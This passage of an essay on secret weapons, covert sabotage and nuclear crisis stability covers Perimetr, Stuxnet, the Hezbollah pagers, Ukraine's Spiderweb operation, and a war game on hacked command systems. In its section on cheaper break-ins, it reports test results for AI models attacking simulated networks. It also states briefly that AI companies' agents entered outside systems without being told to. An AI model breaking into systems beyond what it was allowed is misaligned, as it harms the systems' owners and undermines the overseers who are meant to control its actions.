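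These models fit conventional war better than nuclear war. If each side would lose several times what the dispute is worth in a nuclear war, neither would find one attractive, however optimistic it was about winning. A secret weapon would be more dangerous if its owner believed the weapon could disarm the rival, because that belief would lower L1, the owner's expected loss from striking first.

### What governments hide and what they show

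Governments sometimes reveal secret weapons. In 2016 Robert Work described the Pentagon's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long found in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the rival can respond with countermeasures.

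In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover even part of its advantage. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States also developed CANOPY WING in the early 1980s, an electronic warfare program for disrupting Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. It apparently relied on flaws that the Soviets could fix fairly easily, so revealing it would have made little sense.

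By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

A state can sometimes use deception to avoid choosing between revealing a capability and keeping it secret. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long acknowledge that parts of this campaign are only alleged.

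The kind of weapon a state hides matters for crisis stability. Soviet leaders who did not know that the United States could track their submarines had less reason to fear a first strike, so American secrecy may have made them calmer. But American leaders did know, which could have made a first strike more tempting to them. The worst time for the Soviets to discover the tracking and revise their estimates would have been during a crisis.

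The theory in *Conceal or Reveal?* is also about peacetime. A government that reveals a weapon then has time to replace it. In a crisis it might need the weapon within days, and Holmes notes that secrecy is especially valuable at such times. Governments are therefore likely to hide the most during a crisis, when a correct estimate of the balance of forces would be most useful.

### A deterrent that the enemy did not know about

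A hidden weapon for retaliation has almost the opposite effect. One example is Perimetr, the Soviet system for retaliating even if the leadership was dead. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an unremarkable test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, revealed that it was an exercise of Perimetr, which he said worked as follows:

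1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the nuclear missiles.
2. Equipment at the station detects nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff.
3. The station then transmits a launch order through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles launch without any help from their local crews.

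Blair thought the small team at the station only carried out mechanical procedures. Later accounts give people a larger role. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, drawing on interviews with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, reported in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that the final decision to launch fell to someone in a bunker.

Perimetr could not deter American planners who did not know it existed. Suppose they had believed that killing the Soviet leadership would limit American losses to 30, compared with 100 if the Soviet Union struck first. Their threshold for striking first would have been 30 per cent. If Perimetr would have raised American losses after a US first strike to 80, the correct threshold was 80 per cent. An American who knew about CANOPY WING but not Perimetr would have been especially likely to make this mistake.

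The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation of why the Soviets kept Perimetr secret. They were secretive by habit, and they feared that if the Americans knew about the system, they would find a way to disable it. He thought the more interesting reason was that the Soviets also built it "to deter themselves". Perimetr gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, even if nobody in Washington knew about it.

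Perimetr may have reduced the Soviet temptation to launch early, but it did nothing to reduce the American temptation to attack the Soviet leadership. Moscow could have announced the system without describing its antennas and codes, and cited the 1984 test as evidence, though some Americans might still have dismissed it as a bluff. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimetr more than fifteen years after Blair's article, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," ABC News reported in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

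### Factories in place of weapons

The idea that the capacity to build weapons could itself deter an enemy is almost as old as nuclear weapons. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan would have spread internationally run nuclear plants among the main powers. Any country could have seized the plants on its territory to make bombs, but the others could then have done the same, so the first country would have gained little.

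The writer Jonathan Schell revived the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed abolishing nuclear weapons but letting countries stay ready to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". In the 1990s Michael Mazarr described a less drastic version, in which countries would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by taking warheads off missiles, but could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

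Herman Kahn, Schelling and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz were among those who questioned whether such a world would be stable in a crisis. A country that feared its rival was rebuilding would have to start rebuilding too. If it finished ten bombs while the rival still had none, it could destroy the rival's factories or threaten to. The factories would also be easier to find and hit than submarines at sea. Ford takes these problems seriously, but concludes that potential weapons can still help countries cut their actual arsenals further.

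Gubrud's self-copying factories would make the race more dangerous, because each doubling period a country falls behind roughly halves its strength relative to its rival. The table compares this with steady production. In both cases, country A starts on day 0 and country B three days later.

| Day | Ten weapons a day: A and B | A's advantage | Forces double daily: A and B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
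| 3 | 30 and 0 | B has none | 8 and 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 6 | 60 and 30 | 2 to 1 | 64 and 8 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 and 70 | 1.4 to 1 | 1,024 and 128 | 8 to 1 |

With steady production, B is in most danger at the beginning, and A's lead soon matters less. With doubling, A keeps its eight-to-one advantage until it runs short of materials or energy, and B then needs another three days to catch up. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough to ensure that a surprise attack succeeded. He thought a country with inferior technology or resources might start building in secret and then feel compelled to use its lead before losing it.

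The advantage of a secret start depends on how long B takes to respond compared with how fast the forces double. If B responds after a delay d and the doubling time is T, A will be 2^(d/T) times as strong as B. A three-week delay makes A eight times as strong if forces double every week, but only about 8 per cent stronger if they double every six months. Gubrud accepted that fully automated factories without molecular assemblers would probably copy themselves much more slowly, and a secret start would then give A much less of an advantage.

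Software may be an exception, because a military can copy it in minutes. A country with 10,000 remotely piloted drones might make them autonomous with an update, without building new factories that a rival could see. But the update would multiply the force only if the main shortage had been pilots. A country that had also run out of drones would still have to build more.

A hidden build-up can also cause a war before it produces any weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) models a state that can invest in a large shift of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the build-up before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

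Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is secretly building an overwhelming force. B would lose 80 if it had to face such a force, and 20 if it launched a preventive attack now. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so B attacks, although A is probably not building one. If inspectors could reduce B's estimate to 10 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would be only 8, so B would wait. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programs that inspectors later found Iraq had already ended.

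Some people fear that a race to build advanced AI will have the same effect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a state could attack a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The post emphasizes commitment problems more than secrecy, because a state that gained such power could not credibly promise how it would use it. Secrecy would still increase the risk of an attack, because the lagging state would have to guess how close its rival was.

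### Weapons that are hard to test and soon out of date

Cyber weapons are often both secret and untested. Green and Long give the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before or during launch. Such an attack exploits a flaw in the target's equipment, which North Korea could fix if it discovered it. A test against the real missiles might reveal the flaw, and the value of a test against a copy depends on how closely the copy matches the real equipment. A failed launch would be weak evidence that the attack had worked, since missiles often fail on their own.

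The flaw may also disappear without anyone discovering the attack, because the target's owner updates the software or replaces a computer. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this each month, the weapon has a 54 per cent chance of still working after a year and 29 per cent after two. If an attack needs three independent flaws, each with the same monthly risk, the chance that all three remain open after a year is only about 16 per cent. The attacker can check whether the weapon still works only by looking inside the target's systems again, which risks discovery. Devices that a state hides there in peacetime make this easier but can also be found.

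As with opposing swarms, nobody can test weapons that learn from data in advance against the enemy's actual response. A program trained to recognize missile launchers can do well in every exercise and fail when the enemy changes its camouflage. Retraining may correct the failure, but it also produces a different program, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

An owner who knows all this should be less confident of success, which is a reason not to start a war. But a weapon that may stop working next month also encourages early use. The temptation is greatest for a state with one excellent method of attack and no replacement. A state that could find new flaws as quickly as its rival repaired old ones would have less reason to hurry. By Green and Long's reasoning, it would also lose less by revealing one of its methods to strengthen deterrence.

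### Whether uncertainty keeps the peace

Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. In bargaining theory, hidden strength is dangerous when it makes both sides optimistic, but not all uncertainty does that. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study that predicted less conflict when the outcome of a war is more uncertain. Other states might join either side, and their support could decide a war between evenly matched opponents. A much stronger state has less reason to hesitate. Fearon similarly argues that if new military technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care mostly about survival may find war less attractive.

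Many analysts expect AI to help an attacker find missiles and submarines. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI can also help the defender deceive those searching for them, and so may make war more uncertain. An attacker that cannot trust its information about the enemy's forces cannot be sure of disarming them.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers and 900 decoys, and its enemy has 300 warheads to use against them. If the enemy cannot tell launchers from decoys, it destroys about 30 launchers and 70 survive. If its software correctly identifies 90 of the launchers but also mistakes half the decoys for launchers, the enemy has 540 apparent targets, and about 50 launchers survive. If the software mistakes only a tenth of the decoys, there are 180 apparent targets, the enemy can attack them all, and about ten launchers or fewer survive.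 Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender therefore depends on whose software improves faster, which neither side can easily find out in peacetime.

Geist's argument is a good answer to the assumption that AI must make a disarming strike possible, but deception deters only an attacker that knows it may be deceived. An attacker that has never heard of the decoys will trust its false picture and may attack with confidence, much as an American planner who didn't know about Perimetr might have done. Deterrence through uncertainty therefore works best if a state reveals that it deceives its enemies and hides only the details.

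The same uncertainty can also make the defender more afraid. In the first-strike model, doubts about finding the launchers raise L1 and make striking first less attractive, while confusion about what the enemy is doing can raise p, the estimated probability that it is about to attack. If good decoys raised a country's threshold for striking first from 30 to 60 per cent, they would make the crisis safer even if p doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, but more dangerous if p rose to 70 per cent. Sufficiently convincing decoys could cause such a rise, because a hundred false launchers leaving their bases to confuse an attacker would look much like preparations for an attack.

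## Spying and sabotage devices placed in peacetime

A pre-positioned device is hardware or software that one state hides in another's territory or networks in peacetime, for spying or for later sabotage. Even a device meant only for spying can look like preparation for an attack. A program that copies files from a submarine base needs the same access as one that erases them, and its owner can turn the first into the second by sending an update. A victim who finds the program before then learns little about what its owner intended.

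Physical devices are somewhat easier to judge, because an engineer can open a hidden box and see whether it contains a microphone or explosives. But an engineer who finds a bomb still can't tell from it whether its owner planned to use it next week or only if war broke out.

### Insects and software

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud imagined "covertly infiltrated sabotage and intelligence devices, as small as tiny insects". The devices might swarm onto a rival's weapons at a set time or quietly disable them at critical points. He thought merely sending them into another country would create "an ambiguous zone between war and peace". Governments have usually tolerated peacetime spying, but a technologically backward state that found such devices might get no other warning before it lost its weapons.

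Hardware is still far from this. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, found nanotechnology in sunscreens, coatings and electronics, but wrote that the predicted new class of weapons "remains to be realized". The Black Hornet, a pocket-sized helicopter that many armies use for scouting, weighs tens of grams and flies for about half an hour. Harvard's RoboBee is closer to the size of an insect, but its first flights without a power cable, in 2019, each lasted less than a second. In 2025 a Chinese military university showed a mosquito-sized drone on television but published no evidence of its range or endurance.

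Software can already do much of what Gubrud imagined for his insects. It costs almost nothing to copy and can lie dormant in a computer for years.

### What states have hidden so far

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found Stuxnet, a program that had been damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It made the machines spin at destructive speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on USB sticks. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted responsibility. Researchers traced its development to 2005, about four years before the main attacks. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran admitted only to problems with a limited number.

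Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. Microsoft disclosed the group's activities in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies said that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on the victims' computers, which left little evidence. There is no public evidence that it has sabotaged anything, and China denies involvement.

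On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel had hidden a few grams of explosive in each pager and sold the pagers to Hezbollah through intermediaries. Early Lebanese counts put the toll over the two days at 37 dead and about 3,000 injured, and later counts were somewhat higher. According to the Washington Post, the walkie-talkies began reaching Lebanon in 2015, and for nine years Israel used them only to eavesdrop, while keeping the option of detonating them. Axios reported that Israel set off the pagers when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the sabotage.

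On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases from inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. Its security service smuggled in small drones and then wooden crates, which it mounted on trucks. The crate roofs opened by remote control, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky hails Ukraine’s ‘brilliant operation’ to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft* (2025). Ukrinform's *Ukraine updates assessment of mission targeting Russian bombers* reports that the drivers who parked the trucks near the bases did not know what they were carrying. Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half, according to Meduza's *Ukraine's Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025). An opinion piece on TRT World, a Turkish news site, says the 117 drones cost less than $1,000 each and combined autonomous navigation with human control. Some reportedly used software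 trained on museum aircraft to find weak points such as fuel tanks.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine claimed to have disabled 34 per cent of Russia's strategic bombers (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's General Staff confirms striking 41 Russian bombers*). NATO and American officials gave lower figures for the aircraft destroyed (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes*, 2025; Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied that Ukraine had destroyed any (TASS, *Russia to repair aircraft damaged after Ukraine’s June 1 attack*).

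| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 hit | At least 13, according to one official; about half of the 41, according to Zelensky |
| NATO official | About 40 damaged | 10 to 13 in Novaya Gazeta Europe; 10 to 30 in Meduza |
| US officials | Up to 20 hit | About 10 |
| Russia | "Several" damaged | None |

If 41 aircraft were 34 per cent of the fleet, the fleet had about 120, and losing ten would mean losing about 8 per cent. Russia had used these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine had therefore destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force with cheap drones that nobody had noticed.

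Twelve days later, Israel opened its war against Iran with a similar operation. Agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had smuggled drones and other weapons into Iran and set up a launch site near Tehran. On the first night, Israel used these weapons to attack missile launchers and air defences while its aircraft struck from outside. Most of the details come from Israeli officials, and accounts of how long the preparation took range from months to years. Because the aircraft attacked similar targets, it is hard to tell how much the hidden weapons destroyed.

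Hezbollah, Russia and Iran apparently learned of the hidden weapons only when the attacks began. Even if a government searches its bases and finds nothing, it can't be sure they are free of such weapons.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan explained why even a state that only wants to defend itself may break into a rival's networks. Intrusions take time to prepare, so a state that wants the option of sabotage in a war has to get in beforehand. Watching the rival's computers is also one of the best ways to learn of a coming attack. A rival that discovers the intrusion can't tell which motive led to it, so it may assume the worst and break into the other state's networks in response.

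*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) applies this to nuclear command systems. An intruder might only want to confirm that its rival's deterrent works, which would usually make a crisis safer. But the victim knows that a successful attack could disable its nuclear force at little cost to the attacker, and that Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. If the victim finds the intrusion in peacetime, it will enter the next crisis more suspicious. If it finds the intrusion during a crisis, it may conclude that its rival has already begun a first strike.

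The location of a device sometimes helps to show whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because the water companies it targeted had few secrets worth stealing. Location doesn't help at a nuclear submarine base, which is a valuable target for both spies and saboteurs.

### Secret access to a nuclear command system

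Lindsay lists 21 ways in which hacking could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. He judges four plausible and thinks many of the others would require several further assumptions. Most involve confusion, panic or misjudgment, but he considers the most dangerous to be the cyber commitment problem, which could trap even clear-headed governments.

Suppose country A can secretly cut the link between country B's leaders and their missiles. If A had an advantage in bombers, it could show them to B, and B might give way. But if A reveals that it can cut the link, B will fix the weakness, so A says nothing. A expects B's retaliation to fail, while B expects its nuclear threat to work, and neither sees a reason to back down. Fearon described this kind of disagreement about strength. The fear of nuclear retaliation also no longer restrains A, because A believes it has disabled B's ability to retaliate.

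A also has a reason to act early, because it may lose its access once fighting starts if B moves to backup channels or loses some of the computers that A has entered. Israel apparently faced the same pressure with the pagers when it feared they would be discovered.

Lindsay thinks the most dangerous rivalry is between a country with a small arsenal and weak network defences, such as North Korea, and a stronger nuclear power that is good at hacking, such as the United States. He sees a moderate risk among the United States, Russia and China, which have larger forces or better defences. He stresses that all these paths to nuclear war are very unlikely, and that command systems have produced hundreds if not thousands of false alarms without a launch.

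### A war game about hacked command systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested how people respond to such access by running a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

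The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had secret access that would probably let them stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such access to their own system. The third group faced both situations, and the fourth faced neither. The researchers described the access and the vulnerability in almost the same words, and left it unclear how long either would last.

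| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the neighbour's command system, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% across both groups without access | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% across both groups without access | 0% |

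No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had access to the neighbour's command system. If there were nine such teams, and half of all teams had access, the probability that all nine would have it by chance is about 1 in 500. The difference in nuclear alerts is weaker evidence, because with about 29 teams in each group it could easily be due to chance.

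Many players on the vulnerable teams said that the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and some doubted that they could launch at all. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Under Gubrud's theory, we would have expected the vulnerable teams to be more dangerous, because they had the most to fear from waiting.

The teams with access were often overconfident. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of those plans, 39 included hacking the command system, and 19 combined the hacking with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Some teams planned to hack the neighbour even though the researchers had told them they had no access.

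Vulnerable teams created a different danger. Some delegated launch authority to lower-level commanders or proposed to automate it, so that the neighbour could not block retaliation by hacking. One team that had both access and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, which meant that hacking alone could start a nuclear war.

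The game had no live opponent, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the access more powerful than real access is likely to be. Only 16 per cent of the players reported nuclear expertise. The vulnerable teams learned of the problem in a briefing, whereas a real government might discover it suddenly at the height of a crisis.

### An implant at a submarine base

Imagine that country B keeps most of its nuclear weapons on submarines. In a severe crisis with country A, B's technicians find unfamiliar software in the maintenance computers at its submarine base. The software copies files and can download new instructions. It could have several explanations, and B can't tell whether there are more copies aboard the submarines.

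| Explanation | What it implies about A's plans | What it implies for B's submarines |
|---|---|---|
| A placed the software years ago to spy | Nothing new | They work, but A could add sabotage later |
| A is watching for signs that B will attack | A is afraid, and may calm down if it sees none | They work, but A could add sabotage later |
| A wants an option for sabotage if war comes | A is preparing for a war it may not want | They may fail in a war |
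| A is about to attack | B may have hours or days | They may fail very soon |
| A third country, a criminal or a program acting without orders is responsible | Nothing | Unknown |

The discovery raises p, B's estimate of the probability that A will attack. Suppose that p was 10 per cent before. B thinks it would have an 80 per cent chance of finding such software if A were about to attack and, because A spies on everything, a 40 per cent chance if A were not. p then rises to 18 per cent. If the latter chance were only 4 per cent, p would rise to 69 per cent.

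The same software would therefore alarm B much more if B had believed that A did not spy on its submarines. An agreement not to enter nuclear command systems would have the side effect of making any violation that one side discovered more alarming.

The discovery can also lower B's threshold for striking first. In the earlier example based on Kent's measure of cost, that threshold was 93 per cent for a country with well-protected forces and 80 per cent for one with exposed forces. If B thinks there is an even chance that hidden copies of the software would cripple its retaliation, its threshold is about 86 per cent. B should still wait, since even the higher estimate of p is only 69 per cent. But if p had been 30 per cent before the discovery, the estimates would now be 46 and 90 per cent, and the higher one would exceed B's threshold.

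The software would change A's incentives much more if A believed it worked. In the same example, A's threshold falls from 93 to 41 per cent when B's forces become exposed. If A then notices B's technicians removing the software, it knows its advantage will soon disappear. The example, like the war game, suggests that the state that planted the device may be more dangerous than the one that found it.

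B might also fear that the software would block a first strike as well as retaliation. It would then gain little by striking early, which may be why the vulnerable teams in the war game were so cautious. The danger would be greatest if B believed that its missiles still worked but might soon stop working.

B's precautions could also frighten A. Sending the submarines to sea would protect them from an attack on the base, but A might see it as preparation for war. Disconnecting the infected computers could delay B's launches, and A might notice that too.

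### Cheaper break-ins

AI is making some of the work of breaking into computer networks easier. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published results for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert more than ten hours. With the same amount of computation, a leading model from August 2024 completed fewer than two steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed almost ten. That spring Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

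The simulated network had no defenders, so these results do not show that AI could enter a well-guarded military network. In a separate test on an industrial control system, which is closer to what Stuxnet attacked, no model released by February 2026 got past three of seven steps. Newer models are more capable, but a nuclear command system would be much harder to enter than either simulation.

If breaking into systems became easier, an intrusion would also be harder to interpret when discovered, because more states and criminals could be responsible. In 2026 AI companies' agents entered outside systems without being told to, so an intrusion may not reflect any state's intent. If intrusions became very common, each discovery would be weaker evidence of a coming attack. But there would be more discoveries, and more intrusions might give a rival access that worked.

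### Slow, fragile and often discovered

The main objection to Gubrud's fear is that these operations are hard to carry out. Lindsay points out that Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence, although it attacked only enrichment equipment. He expects a working nuclear deterrent to be harder to attack. The attackers would need detailed knowledge of the equipment and of how its operators would react to a failure. They would also have to rehearse the attack and then monitor it without being noticed.

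In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider adds that the structure of the networks affects how vulnerable they are. A country with many different sensors can lose a few without losing its warning, and each type of weapon may require a different method of attack. Command posts are more tempting targets because there are few of them, but to reach one, an attacker might have to tap a fibre-optic cable on the enemy's soil or break into an encrypted radio link. Sabotaging the weapons could mean tampering with components years before they are installed.

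She is more worried about false data than about attempts to shut a system down. Operators who discover one manipulated report may stop trusting all the others. If a hacker disrupted the navigation or communications of a nuclear-armed aircraft on alert, its crew might have to decide quickly whether the fault was the start of an attack. Even a clumsy intrusion that could not disarm anyone could cause this confusion.

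Schneider also reviews studies of past cyber operations, which found little sign that such operations make crises more violent. The studies are good evidence about ordinary hacking but much weaker evidence about a nuclear command system, because no government is publicly known to have found sabotage software in its own command system during a severe crisis.

The physical operations had limits too. Spiderweb hit aircraft parked in the open, and neither Ukraine nor Israel used its hidden drones against submarines at sea or missiles in hardened silos.

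The difficulty of these operations makes a disarming attack less likely, but does much less to reduce the danger of misunderstanding. Suppose a state hides a device at each of ten of its rival's nuclear bases, and the rival has a 3 per cent chance each month of finding the device at any one base. After 18 months, about the time Ukraine needed for Spiderweb, each device has a 58 per cent chance of still being hidden, but the chance that all ten are still hidden is only about 0.4 per cent. The state would probably be unable to disarm its rival, and the rival would almost certainly have found at least one device.

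## Where confrontation ends and war begins

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud predicted that hidden spying and sabotage devices "would blur the distinction between confrontation and war". That distinction was never entirely clear. International law sets one limit, governments announce others, and rivals sometimes respect unwritten ones. Sabotage can weaken all of these limits, because the victim often doesn't know who did it, whether it was serious enough to warrant a response, or even that it has happened.

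### The legal line

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. Arming rebels in another country could be an unlawful use of force without being an armed attack. The victim of such a lesser use of force may protest, sue or impose sanctions, but it may not go to war. The United States rejects this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Two nuclear powers could therefore disagree about whether an act of sabotage entitles the victim to respond with force.

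Lawyers apply the same test to hacking by analogy. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), which experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-backed research centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a physical operation that would qualify. The experts agreed that Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but they split over whether it was also an armed attack. Spying is not a use of force, so a program that only copies files falls below both thresholds, though it would cross them if its owner later used it to blow up a power station. The law gives little guidance on how to treat the program in the years before that, when it could be used for either purpose.

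The victim also has to prove who attacked it. In April 1988 a mine nearly sank the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched an Iranian series. Fifteen years later the International Court of Justice called the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. It also found that the incidents the United States cited did not amount to an armed attack, even when taken together.

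Delay weakens the victim's case further. Self-defence is supposed to stop an attack or keep it from continuing, and most lawyers regard a strike long afterwards as an illegal reprisal. A government that discovers in 2026 that a rival sabotaged a factory in 2021 would struggle to justify a missile strike in reply.

### What governments say they would answer

Russia and the United States have both announced that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on their nuclear forces. President Putin approved Russia's current doctrine in November 2024, as Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with longer-range American missiles, according to the Belfer Center. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that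 the new text requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

*Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, clause 19(c) covers attacks on critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". It does not require the attack to be open or to use explosives, so it could cover a hacker who cuts the link between the general staff and the missiles. Clause 19(e) covers a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border.

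None of these clauses commits Russia to anything. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the doctrine calls for keeping adversaries uncertain about the "scale, time, and place" of any such use.

American policy is similar. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", which the Arms Control Association notes may include non-nuclear attacks on American or allied "nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new formal review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". In August he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that the policy would not change, according to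 *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026).

*Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) quotes China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to a hack or a conventional strike that disabled Chinese missiles. American planners who believed it might feel freer to attack those missiles, while those who doubted it would have no declared threshold for Chinese nuclear use to guide them.

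Governments have a reason to stay vague about which acts they would treat as war, since a rival that knows exactly where the line is can safely go up to it. But a vague threat works poorly against sabotage. A state that places a spying program in a missile base cannot tell whether it has crossed the other side's line. If the victim hasn't found the program, neither side learns anything from the lack of a response.

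### Attacks that hit two forces at once

A state can also cross a declared line without meaning to. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment examined this danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Nuclear and non-nuclear forces are entangled when they share sensors, communication links or bases, so that an attack on one also hits the other.

American early-warning satellites are Acton's main example. They give the first alert of a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missiles and help regional defences shoot them down. In a conventional war with the United States, China would have a good military reason to blind these satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through. To Washington, the attack would look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

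*Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- Crisis instability: the victim fears that it is losing its ability to retaliate and uses its nuclear weapons while it can.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim takes a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear one, even if its own weapons are safe.
- The damage-limitation window: the victim had counted on destroying many enemy missiles and intercepting others if the war turned nuclear. It now sees its means of doing so disappear, and is tempted to act before they are gone.

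The last two matter because they remain even when a country has good submarines. A president could be certain of retaliating and still believe that an attack was coming, or that he was losing his last chance to reduce its damage.

The Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov reach a similar conclusion about their own country in *Entanglement*. They warn that even a local conventional war could become nuclear unintentionally. They think politicians and officers underestimate this risk because they assume escalation would be deliberate.

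Covert sabotage makes the problem worse. After an open missile strike on a satellite ground station, the victim can see what else the attacker hit and judge why. If the station stops working without a visible attack, its operators have to consider whether the cause is a fault, a conventional operation or the start of a nuclear attack. Acton's argument is still a prediction, because no nuclear power has attacked another's warning satellites in a war.

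In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that helps warn Russia of a nuclear attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the idea that any attack on a warning system brings nuclear war close, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could hardly have thought it was preparing a nuclear attack. The same damage from an American weapon would have been far more alarming.

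### Limits that nobody wrote down

Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war without negotiating if both notice the same limit and expect each other to notice it. The best limits are conspicuous and simple. In the Second World War, the main European powers did not use poison gas on the battlefield, though they had large stocks. Both sides could follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, but a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, American bombers generally stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China, even though enemy fighters took off from the other side.

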